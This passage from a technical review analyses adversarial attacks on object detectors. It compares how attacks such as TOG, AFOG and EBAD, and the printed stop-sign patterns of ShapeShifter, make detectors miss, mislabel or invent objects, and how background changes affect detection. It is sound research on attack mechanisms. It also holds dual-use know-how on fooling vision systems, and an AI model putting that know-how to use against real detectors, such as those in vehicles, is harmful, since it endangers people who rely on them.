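*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) proposes capping each part of the loss so that no part can grow without limit and dominate the total. With cross-entropy, however, the size of the gradient at a single logit never exceeds the weight of its box, however large the loss becomes. A part of the loss can still dominate the attack because it covers many boxes or because its logits respond strongly to the pixels. In Choi and Tian's tests, attacking the full loss of YOLOv4 lowered its performance by 55.5 points, almost exactly as much as attacking objectness alone,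 which suggests that objectness dominated the full gradient.

Raising the full loss can make a detector report many false objects or no objects, so the formula alone does not determine which error dominates. In their paper on TOG, Chow and colleagues define a fabrication attack on YOLOv3 as raising the full loss for the objects that the detector found in the clean picture. This is also the formula for an untargeted attack, and it made detectors report many false objects with high confidence. But in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, an untargeted attack by Chow and colleagues made a detector report nothing in a picture of two cats.

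### Detectors with a background label

The dog and cat example assumes that the detector scores each category separately. Faster R-CNN and SSD use a softmax, so any probability that the dog loses must go to another class or to background. Suppose a box has 0.70 for "dog", 0.24 for background, 0.04 for "horse" and 0.02 for everything else. If the dog's logit falls by 3 and the others stay the same, background rises to 0.72, "horse" reaches only 0.12 and the detector reports nothing. If "horse" had started at 0.24 and background at 0.04, the detector would report a horse with a confidence of 0.72. The attack also pushes each wrong class up in proportion to its current probability, which further favours the second most probable class. In these detectors, background confusion therefore depends on how often background is that class.

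An attack on a detector with a background class can also produce confident wrong detections. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, write SSD's classification loss as a sum over object boxes plus a sum over background boxes. In their example pictures, an attacked SSD reported wrong objects with high confidence, though a few pictures cannot show how common this is.

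An attack on the class scores did little harm to YOLOv4, but when Li, Chen and Hu attacked the classification loss of an ordinary Faster R-CNN, its average precision fell almost to zero. The softmax may also explain this difference, because the classification loss in Faster R-CNN also covers the choice between object and background, which YOLOv4 makes with its objectness score.

DETR's "no object" label is also part of a softmax, but DETR has far less imbalance. In an image with seven objects, 93 of its 100 slots have "no object" as their target. Carion and colleagues gave those slots a tenth of the usual weight in the loss, which reduces the effective ratio to about 1.3 to 1. If imbalance is a main cause of background confusion, DETR should suffer less from it than RetinaNet. An attack that raises DETR's loss might also partly counteract itself, because if two slots cover the same dog, it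 pushes the slot paired with the dog away from predicting "dog" and the other slot toward it.

### Overlapping boxes

Several boxes usually fit the same object, and a detector mistakes the object for background only if all of them score below its threshold. Suppose 20 boxes fit a dog and an attack has a 90% chance of pushing each one below the threshold. The detector would miss the dog 12% of the time if the boxes failed independently ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$) and 90% of the time if they always failed together. Boxes on the same dog share most of their pixels and features, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

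This redundancy makes misses harder to cause than false boxes, because a false box needs only one of RetinaNet's 163,206 boxes to cross the threshold. It doesn't make renaming the dog easier than hiding it, because to rename the dog completely, an attack must suppress every well-placed "dog" box and also raise another category's score.

Training rules affect how well an untargeted attack overcomes the redundancy of overlapping boxes. RetinaNet treats every anchor with an IoU of at least 0.5 as an object box, so raising its loss lowers the object scores of all these anchors. YOLOv3 assigns each object to a single box and leaves other boxes whose IoU with the object exceeds 0.5 out of the objectness loss. An attack on that loss lowers the scores of those other boxes only indirectly, through the features they share with the assigned box. The patches that Liang and colleagues designed for ordinary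 detectors avoid this problem by lowering the highest "person" score, whichever box has it.

In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, the attack took about 580 rounds to stop a detector with a threshold of 0.50 from finding any objects in a picture where an orange overlaps a person. It took about 75 rounds on a picture with separate objects. Overlapping objects may give the attack more boxes to suppress in the same area, but the two pictures also differ in other ways.

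### Predictions that separate the mechanisms

If the threshold causes most misses, lowering it after an attack should recover boxes with the right label in the right place. If the recovered boxes have the wrong labels, that would point to class confusion. The detector would more likely have failed at an earlier stage if none of the boxes are well placed. Lowering the threshold should also recover fewer objects under PGD than under FGSM at the same budget, because PGD can keep increasing the loss by lowering an object's score after it has fallen below the threshold.

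To test the class imbalance explanation, researchers could train the same detector with different ratios of background to object boxes, then set each version's threshold so that all have equal recall on clean pictures. If the versions trained with more background still lose more objects under attack, imbalance has affected what they learned, but if the difference disappears, imbalance only shifted their scores.

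If the gradient causes both misses and false boxes, both should increase with the pixel budget, while disturbances not computed from the loss should mainly cause misses. Interference with the camera cable did so. When Zlotnikov and colleagues changed the natural background behind objects, misses increased and false boxes decreased, but they had selected backgrounds without detectable objects, which would reduce false boxes anyway. A more direct test would attack the same pictures with the object sum alone, the background sum alone and both together. The object sum alone should hide or rename objects without adding many boxes on empty regions, and the background sum alone should do the reverse.

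## Experiments in which the attacker chooses the error

An attack that only raises a detector's loss produces a mixture of errors that depends on the detector, the picture and the attack. Attacks designed to cause one particular error test background confusion more directly. If objects lie closer to background than to other categories, an attack designed to hide an object should succeed more often than an equally strong attack designed to change its label. The ideal experiment would apply both attacks to the same objects and record the outcome for each object. Few experiments approach this, because most report only mean average precision.

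### Hiding, renaming and inventing objects with TOG

Chow and colleagues designed TOG (targeted adversarial objectness gradient), a family of attacks with different aims. Its vanishing and mislabelling attacks start from a false answer and alter the picture step by step until the detector's output approaches it. For vanishing, the false answer is an empty list of objects. For mislabelling, it is the list of boxes the detector found on the clean picture, each with a wrong label.

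In one version of the attack, Chow and colleagues chose the wrong label that the detector rated most likely for each object, and in the other, the one it rated least likely. In a picture of a person on a bicycle, the most likely wrong labels made SSD detect a dog on a horse. The least likely labels made it detect two buses, each with at least 95% confidence.

The tests used COCO and PASCAL VOC, an older photograph collection with 20 categories. All the attacks had the same pixel budget. The table gives mean average precision:

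| Detector and dataset | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, most likely | Mislabelling, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet backbone), VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet backbone), VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet backbone), COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 |

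Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 with the Darknet backbone lost more accuracy to vanishing than to mislabelling, while both versions of SSD lost more to mislabelling. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* reports that vanishing cut Faster R-CNN's mean average precision from 67.37 to 0.14, while the two mislabelling attacks cut it to 2.14 and 1.44. SSD treats background as one class among many, whereas YOLOv3 has a separate objectness score. This doesn't seem enough to explain why their results differed, because Faster R-CNN also has a background class.

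For each detector, Chow and colleagues also used 12,800 training pictures to compute a single perturbation meant to hide objects in any picture. On VOC, it lowered the mean average precision of the Darknet YOLOv3 to 14.16 but that of SSD512 only to 46.17. At least on YOLOv3, a fixed pattern can do much of the damage of a vanishing attack without being adjusted to each picture. This fits the idea that background acts as a dominant label. Testing that idea would also require a fixed pattern that makes a detector mistake objects for other classes, which TOG does not include.

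### Why mean average precision cannot rank the two errors

Chow and colleagues found that the attack produced the chosen label for a large share of objects when that label was the most likely wrong one, but for fewer than 80% when it was the least likely. This difference is expected, because the attack has to raise a lower score to produce the least likely label. But targeting the least likely label gave the lower mean average precision in every row of the table, so mean average precision doesn't measure how easily an attack reaches its goal.

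An invented example shows why hiding and renaming are hard to compare on this measure. Suppose a detector finds every dog and every horse in a set of pictures with equal numbers of both. One attack hides a share $q$ of the animals, and another swaps the labels of a share $q$. Recall is $1-q$ in both cases. After hiding, all the remaining boxes are correct. After swapping, wrong boxes are mixed with the correct ones, so precision also falls to about $1-q$. If the wrong boxes have the same range of scores as the correct ones, average precision is

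$$AP_{\text{hide}} = 1-q, \qquad AP_{\text{swap}} \approx (1-q)^2 .$$

If both attacks succeed on 90% of the animals, average precision is 10% after the vanishing attack hides them and about 1% after the mislabelling attack swaps their labels. By this rule, SSD512's scores of 9.90 and 2.22 would correspond to success rates of about 88% for vanishing and 83% for mislabelling. The mislabelling attack could therefore have succeeded less often, even though it produced the lower mean average precision.

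The rule is only a rough guide, because the penalty for false labels depends on which categories they are assigned to. If an attack relabeled every object "bus", the false boxes would reduce precision only for buses, and the other categories would be penalized only for missed objects.

Chow and colleagues define a separate success rate for each aim. A vanishing attack succeeds on an object if no reported box, whatever its label, still overlaps the original box enough. A mislabelling attack succeeds if a box in the right place has the chosen label. A fabrication attack succeeds on a picture if the detector reports at least one more box than before. Because these criteria differ, equal success rates for mislabelling and fabrication would not mean that the two attacks were equally difficult.

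For mislabelling, they also measured the share of objects that received any wrong label in the right place. With the least likely labels, this share was close to 100% in all five detectors they tested, though a correct box could still have remained beside the wrong one. For vanishing, they plotted the number of reported boxes, which fell sharply at every confidence threshold. Mislabelling left that number almost unchanged. At this budget, both attacks succeed so often that the experiment can't show which is easier. Smaller budgets, at which the attacks sometimes fail, would be more informative.

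The time each attack took is weak evidence of which error is easier to cause. A TOG attack stops early if it reaches its goal, so an easier goal might take less time. On VOC, hiding objects from the Darknet YOLOv3 took 0.77 seconds per picture, including detection, and renaming them took about 0.95 seconds. On Faster R-CNN, hiding took 1.66 seconds and renaming took slightly less. But in this version of TOG, the vanishing attack uses only the objectness part of the loss, which may make each step faster on YOLOv3.

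Winter and colleagues later reran TOG on YOLOv3 and found it much less effective. Mean average precision fell from 78.72 to 17.22 under the vanishing attack, to 20.53 when the attack targeted the most likely wrong labels, and to 16.44 when it targeted the least likely ones. The same perturbed images lowered the score of another YOLOv3 implementation only from 75.84 to between 66 and 71, whichever error the attacker chose. Here too, the differences between hiding objects and mislabeling them are too small to show which does more damage.

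### Hiding and renaming the same objects

Li and Shafto (2024) came closest to a direct comparison, though their purpose in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* was to test whether an attacker could disguise the target of an attack by altering a different object in the picture, such as altering a sandwich to hide a bottle. They chose COCO pictures with at least two non-overlapping objects that the detector had found correctly. They selected one object at random as the target and let the attack change only the pixels of another.

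Li and Shafto ran vanishing, mislabelling and untargeted attacks, all based on TOG, with the same pictures and the same pairs of objects. The mislabelling attack aimed for a random wrong category. They tested five detectors, including Cascade R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that refines its boxes in several stages. Each success rate covers 4,000 pictures and up to 200 steps of the attack. Li and Shafto plotted these rates without listing them, but the odds ratios and standard errors in their appendix imply roughly these values:

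| Detector | Vanishing | Mislabelling | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 32% | 15% | 8% |
| SSD | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| RetinaNet | 8% | 2% | 9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6% | 3% | 6% |

Vanishing succeeded more often than mislabelling on all five detectors, and every difference was statistically significant. The attack could change each pixel of the altered object by any amount. Limiting the change to 0.05 lowered the success rates only slightly and did not alter the overall pattern.

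On some detectors, the two attacks also used different parts of the loss. On YOLOv3, vanishing attacked objectness and mislabelling attacked the class scores. On Faster R-CNN, vanishing attacked the proposal network as well as the classifier. The comparison is fairer on SSD and RetinaNet, where both attacks used the classification loss. Vanishing still succeeded about one and a half times as often as mislabelling on SSD and more than three times as often on RetinaNet.

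What counts as a successful mislabelling attack is not entirely clear. Li and Shafto write that they used thresholds of 0.3 for IoU and confidence to decide whether an attack had disrupted the target. One of their examples of success is a mislabelling attack on Cascade R-CNN that made a person vanish. If the table includes such cases, the detectors gave wrong labels to even fewer objects than it indicates. If it includes only objects that received the intended label, it leaves out those that received some other wrong label, and wrong labels were more common than it indicates.

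Choosing the label at random also makes mislabelling harder. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could aim for the most likely one, as one version of TOG does. Li and Shafto expected mislabelling to succeed more often when the detector already gave the intended label a higher score on the clean picture. After they accounted for the detector's confidence in the correct label, this was true only for RetinaNet. The score made no significant difference for three detectors, and for YOLOv3 a higher score went with less success. Aiming for a more likely label might therefore not eliminate the gap.

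Li and Shafto had predicted that vanishing would be easier because background fills a large part of the space of possible inputs, which is a version of the argument from diversity. The result agrees with their prediction but doesn't confirm their reason, because the explanation from score thresholds predicts the same result.

The design may also favour hiding. The attack changes the target's surroundings but not its own pixels. Misleading surroundings may weaken the evidence for a bottle without providing much evidence for a bicycle. An attack on the bottle's own pixels might not show the same gap.

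A strong attack can also narrow the gap between vanishing and mislabelling. When Li and Shafto chose low-confidence targets and altered large objects nearby, both attacks succeeded on more than 90% of targets for YOLOv3 and more than 70% for SSD. The TOG experiments are difficult to use for comparing the two aims for the same reason, since both nearly always succeeded.

On Faster R-CNN, the untargeted attack disrupted the target about twice as often as the vanishing attack, although its loss covered every object in the picture. Li and Shafto suggest that the more robust detectors fail only when an attack changes all parts of the loss together. The higher success rate doesn't mean that the untargeted attack hid more objects, because it can also succeed by moving the box. It did so more often when the original box fitted the object badly.

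### Measuring location and naming separately

Winter and colleagues compared more recent attacks using two measures in addition to mean average precision. Their detectors were trained on COCO and tested on images from VOC.

The first measure, APloc, is average precision after merging all categories into one. A box on a dog counts as correct even if its label is "horse", so APloc falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones but not when it only confuses their names. The other measure is the classification success ratio, or CSR. For each real object, it takes the most confident box with sufficient overlap and checks the label:

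$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{\text{objects whose most confident well-placed box has the right label}}{\text{all real objects}} .$$

CSR falls when the detector misses objects as well as when it mislabels them, because the denominator includes objects with no well-placed box. Winter and colleagues nonetheless describe CSR as independent of localisation failures. Distinguishing the two errors requires both CSR and APloc.

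The comparison includes four attacks. EBAD and CAA try to rename objects. CAA also alters the context, using information about which objects usually appear together. OSFD has no particular error as its goal. It suppresses the features that matter most to the detector and amplifies those around them. PhantomSponges uses one fixed perturbation for all pictures to create false objects while preserving the real detections. The table gives the percentage by which each measure fell. The EBAD and OSFD results are for perturbations computed with YOLOv3 as the main target:

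| Attack | YOLOv3: APloc | YOLOv3: CSR | Faster R-CNN: APloc | Faster R-CNN: CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD (renaming) | 19.5 | 51.0 | 21.3 | 52.9 |
| CAA (renaming) | 52.1 | 67.8 | 59.7 | 80.7 |
| OSFD (any error) | 93.5 | 70.2 | 95.2 | 66.0 |
| PhantomSponges (false objects) | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

The EBAD results show that an attack on the whole picture can make a detector mislabel many objects without hiding most of them. EBAD lowered YOLOv3's APloc from 79.6 on clean pictures to about 64, and its CSR from 85.8 to about 42. Average precision can't exceed recall, so at least 64 of every 100 objects still had a well-placed box. Only 42 had the right label on their most confident box, so at least 22 had a wrong one. On clean pictures, at most 14 could have had a wrong label.

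Based on the same figures, up to 36 objects in every 100 could have had no well-placed box, so renaming wasn't necessarily the more common error, though a rough estimate suggests that it was. EBAD removed about 44 objects from the correct count. If its whole effect on APloc came from lost boxes, about 16 of those objects lost their box and about 28 got a wrong name. If part of the effect came from false boxes that EBAD added, fewer objects lost their box and more got a wrong name.

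OSFD has the opposite profile. It cut YOLOv3's APloc by 93.5%, to about 5, but objects lost to background explain only part of that fall. CSR was about 26, so at least 26 of every 100 objects still had a well-placed box with the right label. If YOLOv3 had reported no wrong boxes, APloc would have been at least 26, a fall of no more than 68%. The rest of the fall must come from false, duplicate or badly placed boxes that scored higher than correct ones. Like the untargeted attacks on the Duckiebot frames, OSFD made YOLOv3 add wrong boxes as well as lose correct detections.

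So the aim of an attack strongly affects which error it causes. EBAD lowered CSR more than twice as much as APloc, while OSFD lowered APloc more than CSR. The attacks also differ in other ways. EBAD could change each pixel by up to 30 brightness levels, while OSFD's largest changes were about 7. These limits are a poor guide to strength, because OSFD altered the pictures more than a version of EBAD with a limit of 10, on a measure of visible difference.

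Winter and colleagues found no recent vanishing attack with public code, so their benchmark doesn't include one and can't show whether hiding an object is easier than changing its label. Its results for FCOS and Mask R-CNN also need correction before anyone relies on them. The two rows are identical in every entry, including the clean scores, although the detectors differ in design and in clean mean average precision (78.9 and 86.9).

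An attack may also cause a different error on a detector it was not computed for, so an attacker's choice of error is most reliable on the detector attacked directly. On DETR, EBAD and OSFD kept their profiles, but CAA, which is meant to make detectors mislabel objects, lowered APloc by 35.2% and CSR by only 28.7%, so it harmed the detection of objects more than their classification. In an example by Chow and colleagues, a TOG perturbation that caused SSD300 to mislabel objects made SSD512 report extra objects instead.

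### Vanishing and fabrication on transformer detectors

The attack by Yahn and colleagues on twelve transformer detectors, called AFOG, has one general mode and two modes with a chosen error. The general mode tries to make both the boxes and the labels wrong. The vanishing mode uses an empty list of objects as the false answer, as TOG does. The fabrication mode starts from the detector's full set of candidate boxes, including the weak ones, and treats each as an object with a score of 1. Mean average precision on COCO fell as follows for five of the detectors:

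| Detector | Clean | General | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The vanishing attack reduced accuracy more than the general attack on all twelve detectors except the smallest DETR, and more than the fabrication attack on all except AlignDETR. DETA resisted the general attack best but lost nearly all its accuracy to the vanishing attack.

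One possible reason is that the vanishing attack pushes every candidate toward the same outcome, while raising the training loss can push two slots on the same object in opposite directions. Yahn and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The low scores also don't show that fabrication is harder than hiding. A fabrication attack that leaves every real detection in place can lower average precision only slightly if the false boxes have lower confidence scores than the real ones. AFOG has no mislabelling mode, so it can't show whether it is easier to make a transformer miss objects than mislabel them.

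For DETR, even the vanishing result is ambiguous, because the usual scoring leaves out "no object" labels. If Yahn and colleagues used this scoring, an attack that only lowered the scores for all real categories in proportion would not have changed average precision. The fall from 42.1 to 4.5 would then mean that the attack had also moved boxes, changed their best category or changed the order of their scores.

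The perturbations are also sensitive to small changes in processing. AFOG resizes each picture before attacking it. When Winter and colleagues tested a version with a larger budget against DETR on VOC, mean average precision was 13.23 at the attacked size and 66.56 after they returned the same pictures to their original size.

### Printed stop signs

Attacks on real objects also show what happens when renaming fails. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) printed stop signs with visible patterns in their red areas and tested them on a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. One pattern was designed to make the detector report a person, another to make it report a sports ball, and a third was untargeted. Each pattern had a strong version and a weaker, less conspicuous one.

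Chen and colleagues photographed every sign indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle. They also filmed the strong versions from a car that drove slowly towards them. The table sorts the photographs and video frames by the detector's most confident label for the sign, with a threshold of 0.3:

| Test | Pattern | Wrong label | No detection | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, strong version | Person | 13 | 1 | 1 |
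| Photographs, strong version | Sports ball | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Photographs, strong version | Untargeted | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Photographs, weak version | Person | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Photographs, weak version | Sports ball | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Photographs, weak version | Untargeted | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Video, strong version | Person | 190 | 214 | 1 |
| Video, strong version | Sports ball | 161 | 284 | 0 |
| Video, strong version | Untargeted | 6 | 361 | 0 |

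In the indoor photographs, the strong patterns mostly changed the sign's label. The untargeted pattern did too, usually making the detector report a clock. An attack without a chosen error can therefore cause far more class confusion than background confusion, even in a detector with a background class. The targeted patterns did not always produce the intended label. The sports-ball pattern produced "cake" in eight photographs and "sports ball" in six.

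In the videos, the same patterns mostly made the detector miss the sign. It reported no object at the printed sign in 53% of the frames with the person pattern, 64% of those with the sports-ball pattern and 98% of those with the untargeted pattern. Distance alone can't explain these misses, because the detector found an ordinary stop sign beside the printed one in every frame. But at some distances, the patterns may have removed the evidence for a stop sign without providing enough evidence for anything else. In the sports-ball video, the wrong label appeared as the car came closer.

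When the weak untargeted pattern fooled the detector, the sign disappeared in five of eight photographs, compared with one of eleven for the strong version. The threshold explanation predicts this difference, since a weaker attack may lower the correct score without raising another one above the threshold. But the other two weak patterns rarely made the sign disappear, and these are small numbers from a few printed signs. The video frames are not independent tests, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

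The confidence threshold also affects how many errors count as wrong labels and how many as missed signs. Chen and colleagues used 0.3 instead of the software's default of 0.5 to set a stricter test for their attack. With the strong person pattern, four of the thirteen "person" labels had a confidence between 0.41 and 0.49. At the default threshold, the detector would have missed the sign in those four photographs, giving nine wrong labels and five missed signs instead of thirteen and one.

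## Experiments that change the background in the picture

Li and Shafto hid objects by altering other objects in the same picture, so whether a detector finds a bottle depends partly on pixels outside the bottle. Other researchers have measured this dependence by changing an object's surroundings but not the object itself. Detectors missed many more objects even when some of these researchers swapped one ordinary background for another, without any attack.

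### Ordinary backgrounds behind single objects

For the main test in ContextShift, Zlotnikov and colleagues used 1,079 COCO pictures with one labelled object each. They cut out the object and pasted it onto 30 photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes such as forests, kitchens and pubs. Five detectors then searched the new pictures at a confidence threshold of 0.25. The table gives the average change per picture, relative to the original photographs:

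| Detector | Missed objects | False boxes | All reported boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% |

With the new backgrounds, the detectors' errors shifted towards mistaking objects for background. If the detectors had often given objects the wrong class instead, the number of false boxes would have risen, but it fell by a third or more. They may still have misclassified some objects without raising the total, because the new backgrounds contained no detectable objects and so removed other false boxes.

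The rise for Faster R-CNN looks far worse than the rise for Deformable DETR, but the percentages depend on how many objects each detector missed at the start. A rough calculation recovers those numbers. Let $m$ be the misses and $f$ the false boxes per original picture. With one object per picture, a detector reports $1-m+f$ boxes. For Faster R-CNN, the three percentages then require

$$1 - 3.271\,m + 0.582\,f = 0.651\,(1 - m + f).$$

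If $f$ lies between 0 and 1, Faster R-CNN missed 11 to 13 of every 100 objects before the swap and 35 to 44 after it. Deformable DETR missed 21 to 33 before and 39 to 63 after. The swap therefore made both detectors miss a similar number of additional objects, and Faster R-CNN's misses rose by a larger percentage mainly because it started with fewer.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of nearly all COCO validation pictures with artificial ones. On average, the detectors missed 13% more objects on a plain colour, 20% more on a smooth gradient and 32% more on coarse, blurry noise. YOLO26M, however, missed 3% fewer objects on the plain colour.

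They attribute most of the misses to missing boxes rather than low scores, but they don't count boxes that score below 0.01. Deformable DETR outputs a fixed number of boxes for every picture, so an object counted as having no box may have a well-placed one whose score has fallen below 0.01.

### Why the most typical scenes are not the easiest

To sort the backgrounds, Zlotnikov and colleagues scored how typical each scene is for each object. They ran YOLO-World, a detector that takes its categories as text, on about 1.8 million Places365 pictures and recorded which COCO objects appear in which of the 365 kinds of scene. Their compatibility score is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

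$$\mathrm{NPMI}(o,c) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(o,c)}{P(o)\,P(c)}}{-\log P(o,c)},$$

where $P(o)$ is the share of pictures that contain object $o$, $P(c)$ the share that show scene $c$, and $P(o,c)$ the share that do both. The score is 0 if the object and the scene coincide as often as chance predicts, 1 if they always occur together, and close to −1 if they almost never do. Suppose 1% of all pictures contain a pizza and 0.3% show a pizzeria. Chance predicts that 0.003% do both. If the true share is 0.2%, the score is about 0.68. In the actual data, pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

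Detection was best against backgrounds that were moderately compatible with the object. The share of objects with at least one well-placed box fell by 22.5% in the least compatible fifth of the backgrounds, 3.6% in the middle fifth and 9.9% in the most compatible fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that an unlikely scene gives the detector no supporting evidence, while a pasted object in a very typical scene lacks the lighting, size and position that such objects usually have there.

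Their own test on unedited photographs casts doubt on the second half of this explanation. They used a classifier to label the scene in each COCO validation picture and sorted about 36,000 objects into five equal groups by compatibility. Compared with the middle group, detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible group and 8% to 23% more in the most compatible one. The objects in these photographs have their natural lighting, size and position, so clumsy pasting can't explain the extra misses in the most compatible group. The groups may contain different objects. A typical kitchen, for example, may hold many small, half-hidden cups and bottles.

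Several controls test whether the editing or the score produced the main result. Five ways of blending the object into its new background, from a raw paste to strong smoothing, gave curves of the same general shape. A deliberately meaningless score, based on the spelling of the object and scene names, gave flat curves, as expected, and misses still rose by 40% to 126%. But with a score based on how often the object and scene appear together in COCO captions, the change in misses ranged from a 15% fall to a 23% rise, and three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than on the original pictures. The size of the increase therefore seems to depend heavily on which backgrounds count most in the average. The number of reported boxes fell more consistently, by 32% to 43% under both alternative scores.

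### Attacks confined to the background

An attacker can design a background that harms detection more than a naturally unfavourable one. In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) replaced everything outside the labelled objects with the same computed pattern in every picture. They optimised the pattern to lower the detector's confidence and shrink its boxes, making this a vanishing attack that leaves the objects themselves unchanged. The attack has no pixel budget, and the pattern is plainly visible.

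On COCO, the pattern reduced the mean average precision of YOLOv5x, the largest YOLOv5 model tested, from 0.689 to 0.261. Random noise in the same place reduced it only to 0.593. Losing the natural background thus accounts for 0.096 of the 0.428 drop, and the computed pattern for the remaining 0.332. The gap between random noise and a computed pattern was smaller for other detectors. RetinaNet's score fell from 0.556 to 0.454 with random noise and to 0.368 with a pattern computed for it.

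Lian and colleagues report that their patterns also work well on detectors they were not computed for, but this effect looks much weaker when compared with that of random noise. The YOLOv5x pattern reduced RetinaNet's score to 0.431, only slightly below the 0.454 for noise. Most of the damage to RetinaNet therefore came from losing the natural background.

The attack often failed when an object appeared among others, such as a phone in front of a person, passengers in a bus or things scattered on a table. One likely reason is that the attack leaves all labelled objects intact, so the phone keeps much of its natural surroundings.

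Much smaller changes can also work. Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, placed a few faint patches near the objects in 2,000 COCO pictures. The patches started at a fifth of an object's size and could grow during the attack. One part of the loss weakened correct detections, another moved their boxes, and a third raised the scores of false boxes on the background. This separation makes it possible to compare the aims on the same detectors. The table gives mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for four of the thirteen:

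| Detector (backbone) | Clean | Random noise | Weaken correct detections | Add false boxes | All three aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 66.0 | 65.8 | 39.9 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 62.4 | 62.5 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 41.9 |
| SSD (VGG16) | 48.3 | 47.8 | 36.9 | 26.2 | 24.5 |
| YOLOv2 (MobileNet) | 46.6 | 45.4 | 35.7 | 23.6 | 22.3 |

Adding false boxes did more damage than weakening correct detections on all eight one-stage detectors. Of the five versions of Faster R-CNN, it did less damage on four and the same on one. The attack on Faster R-CNN targets only the proposal network, so the second stage can still reject a false candidate but can't recover an object that never reaches it. In the proposal network, the only alternative to "object" is background, so weakening a correct detection always pushes it towards background. In a one-stage detector, the same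 loss raises whichever wrong class already scores highest, which may be another object category.

The patches lost their effect as Li and colleagues moved them away from the objects, and they reduced detection accuracy most for small objects. For Faster R-CNN with the VGG16 backbone, mean average precision fell from 19.5 to 4.4 on the smallest quarter of objects but only from 64.1 to 60.7 on the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that the network takes in more of the surroundings, relative to the object, when the object is small. If so, detectors depend on context partly because of object size, regardless of how varied the background is.

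Even a distant patch can impair detection if it is conspicuous enough. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) reports a test with a patch in the top left corner that covered less than 6% of the picture and touched no object of the attacked category. The patch lowered the mean average precision of YOLOv2 on PASCAL VOC from 76.04 to 55.42, while a white patch and a random one had no effect. Saha and colleagues excluded false boxes on the patch itself, so these can't explain the drop. Average precision fell most for trains and aeroplanes, by about 35 points each, and by only 5 for dining tables.

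This result is weaker evidence of background confusion than it first appears. The patch lowered the probability of one category and left objectness alone, so YOLOv2 may have labelled some of the lost aeroplanes as something else. When Saha and colleagues attacked objectness instead, which is closer to a test of hiding objects, mean average precision fell to 58.49. They also built a version of YOLOv2 whose later layers could not combine information from neighbouring positions. A corner patch had no effect on it (59.55 without the patch and 59.57 with it), but its accuracy on clean pictures was 17 points below the ordinary version's. Using context thus makes a detector more accurate but also easier to attack with a patch placed away from the object.

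*Out-of-the-box* compares the influence of pixels inside and outside an object's box by searching for a minimal set of pixels that still produces a detection when everything else is masked. In 62% of cases, part of this set lay outside the box. Disturbing only the outside part removed 3.3% of a YOLO model's detections, compared with 7.8% for the inside part. For RT-DETR, the figures were 0.07% and 0.10%. Detectors therefore often use an object's surroundings as evidence, but the object itself usually matters more.

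### A study in which the background hardly mattered

Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, concluded nearly the opposite, that the detector they tested relies on what is inside the box and makes too little use of the scene. They collected unaltered photographs that detectors got confidently wrong, such as one of a shark that a detector called an aeroplane. To test whether the background contributed to such errors, they took the object that Mask R-CNN detected most confidently in each picture and placed it on six new backgrounds: underwater, beach, forest, road, mountain and sky. The object's class probability changed little on average, both in their collection and in COCO, and the shark was still classified as an aeroplane on the underwater background.

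The way Lau and colleagues measured the change may explain much of the disagreement. They matched each box on the original picture with a box on the new one and compared the two probabilities. An object that the detector misses on the new background has no second box to match. Suppose Mask R-CNN detects 100 objects, each with a probability of 0.9, and on a new background it misses 30 of them and gives the other 70 a probability of 0.88. The average for the matched boxes falls by about 2%. If the missed objects counted as zero, the average would fall by about 32%. Lau and colleagues do not explain how they treated objects without a match.

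ContextShift supports this reading with a similar measure. Among objects that kept a well-placed box, the average score changed by between −3.3% and +0.8%, depending on how compatible the background was. Both studies found that the background hardly affects this score. They disagree only because Zlotnikov and colleagues also counted the objects that disappeared.

The choice of objects probably also contributes, because keeping only the most confident object in each picture favours clear, easy ones. In *Out-of-the-box*, more confident detections tended to have more of their sufficient pixels inside the box, so detecting these objects should depend less on their surroundings. The difference in detector is a less likely explanation, since Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN, which lost many objects in ContextShift. Repeating the test with the same six backgrounds and counting the vanished objects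 would show how much of the disagreement remains.

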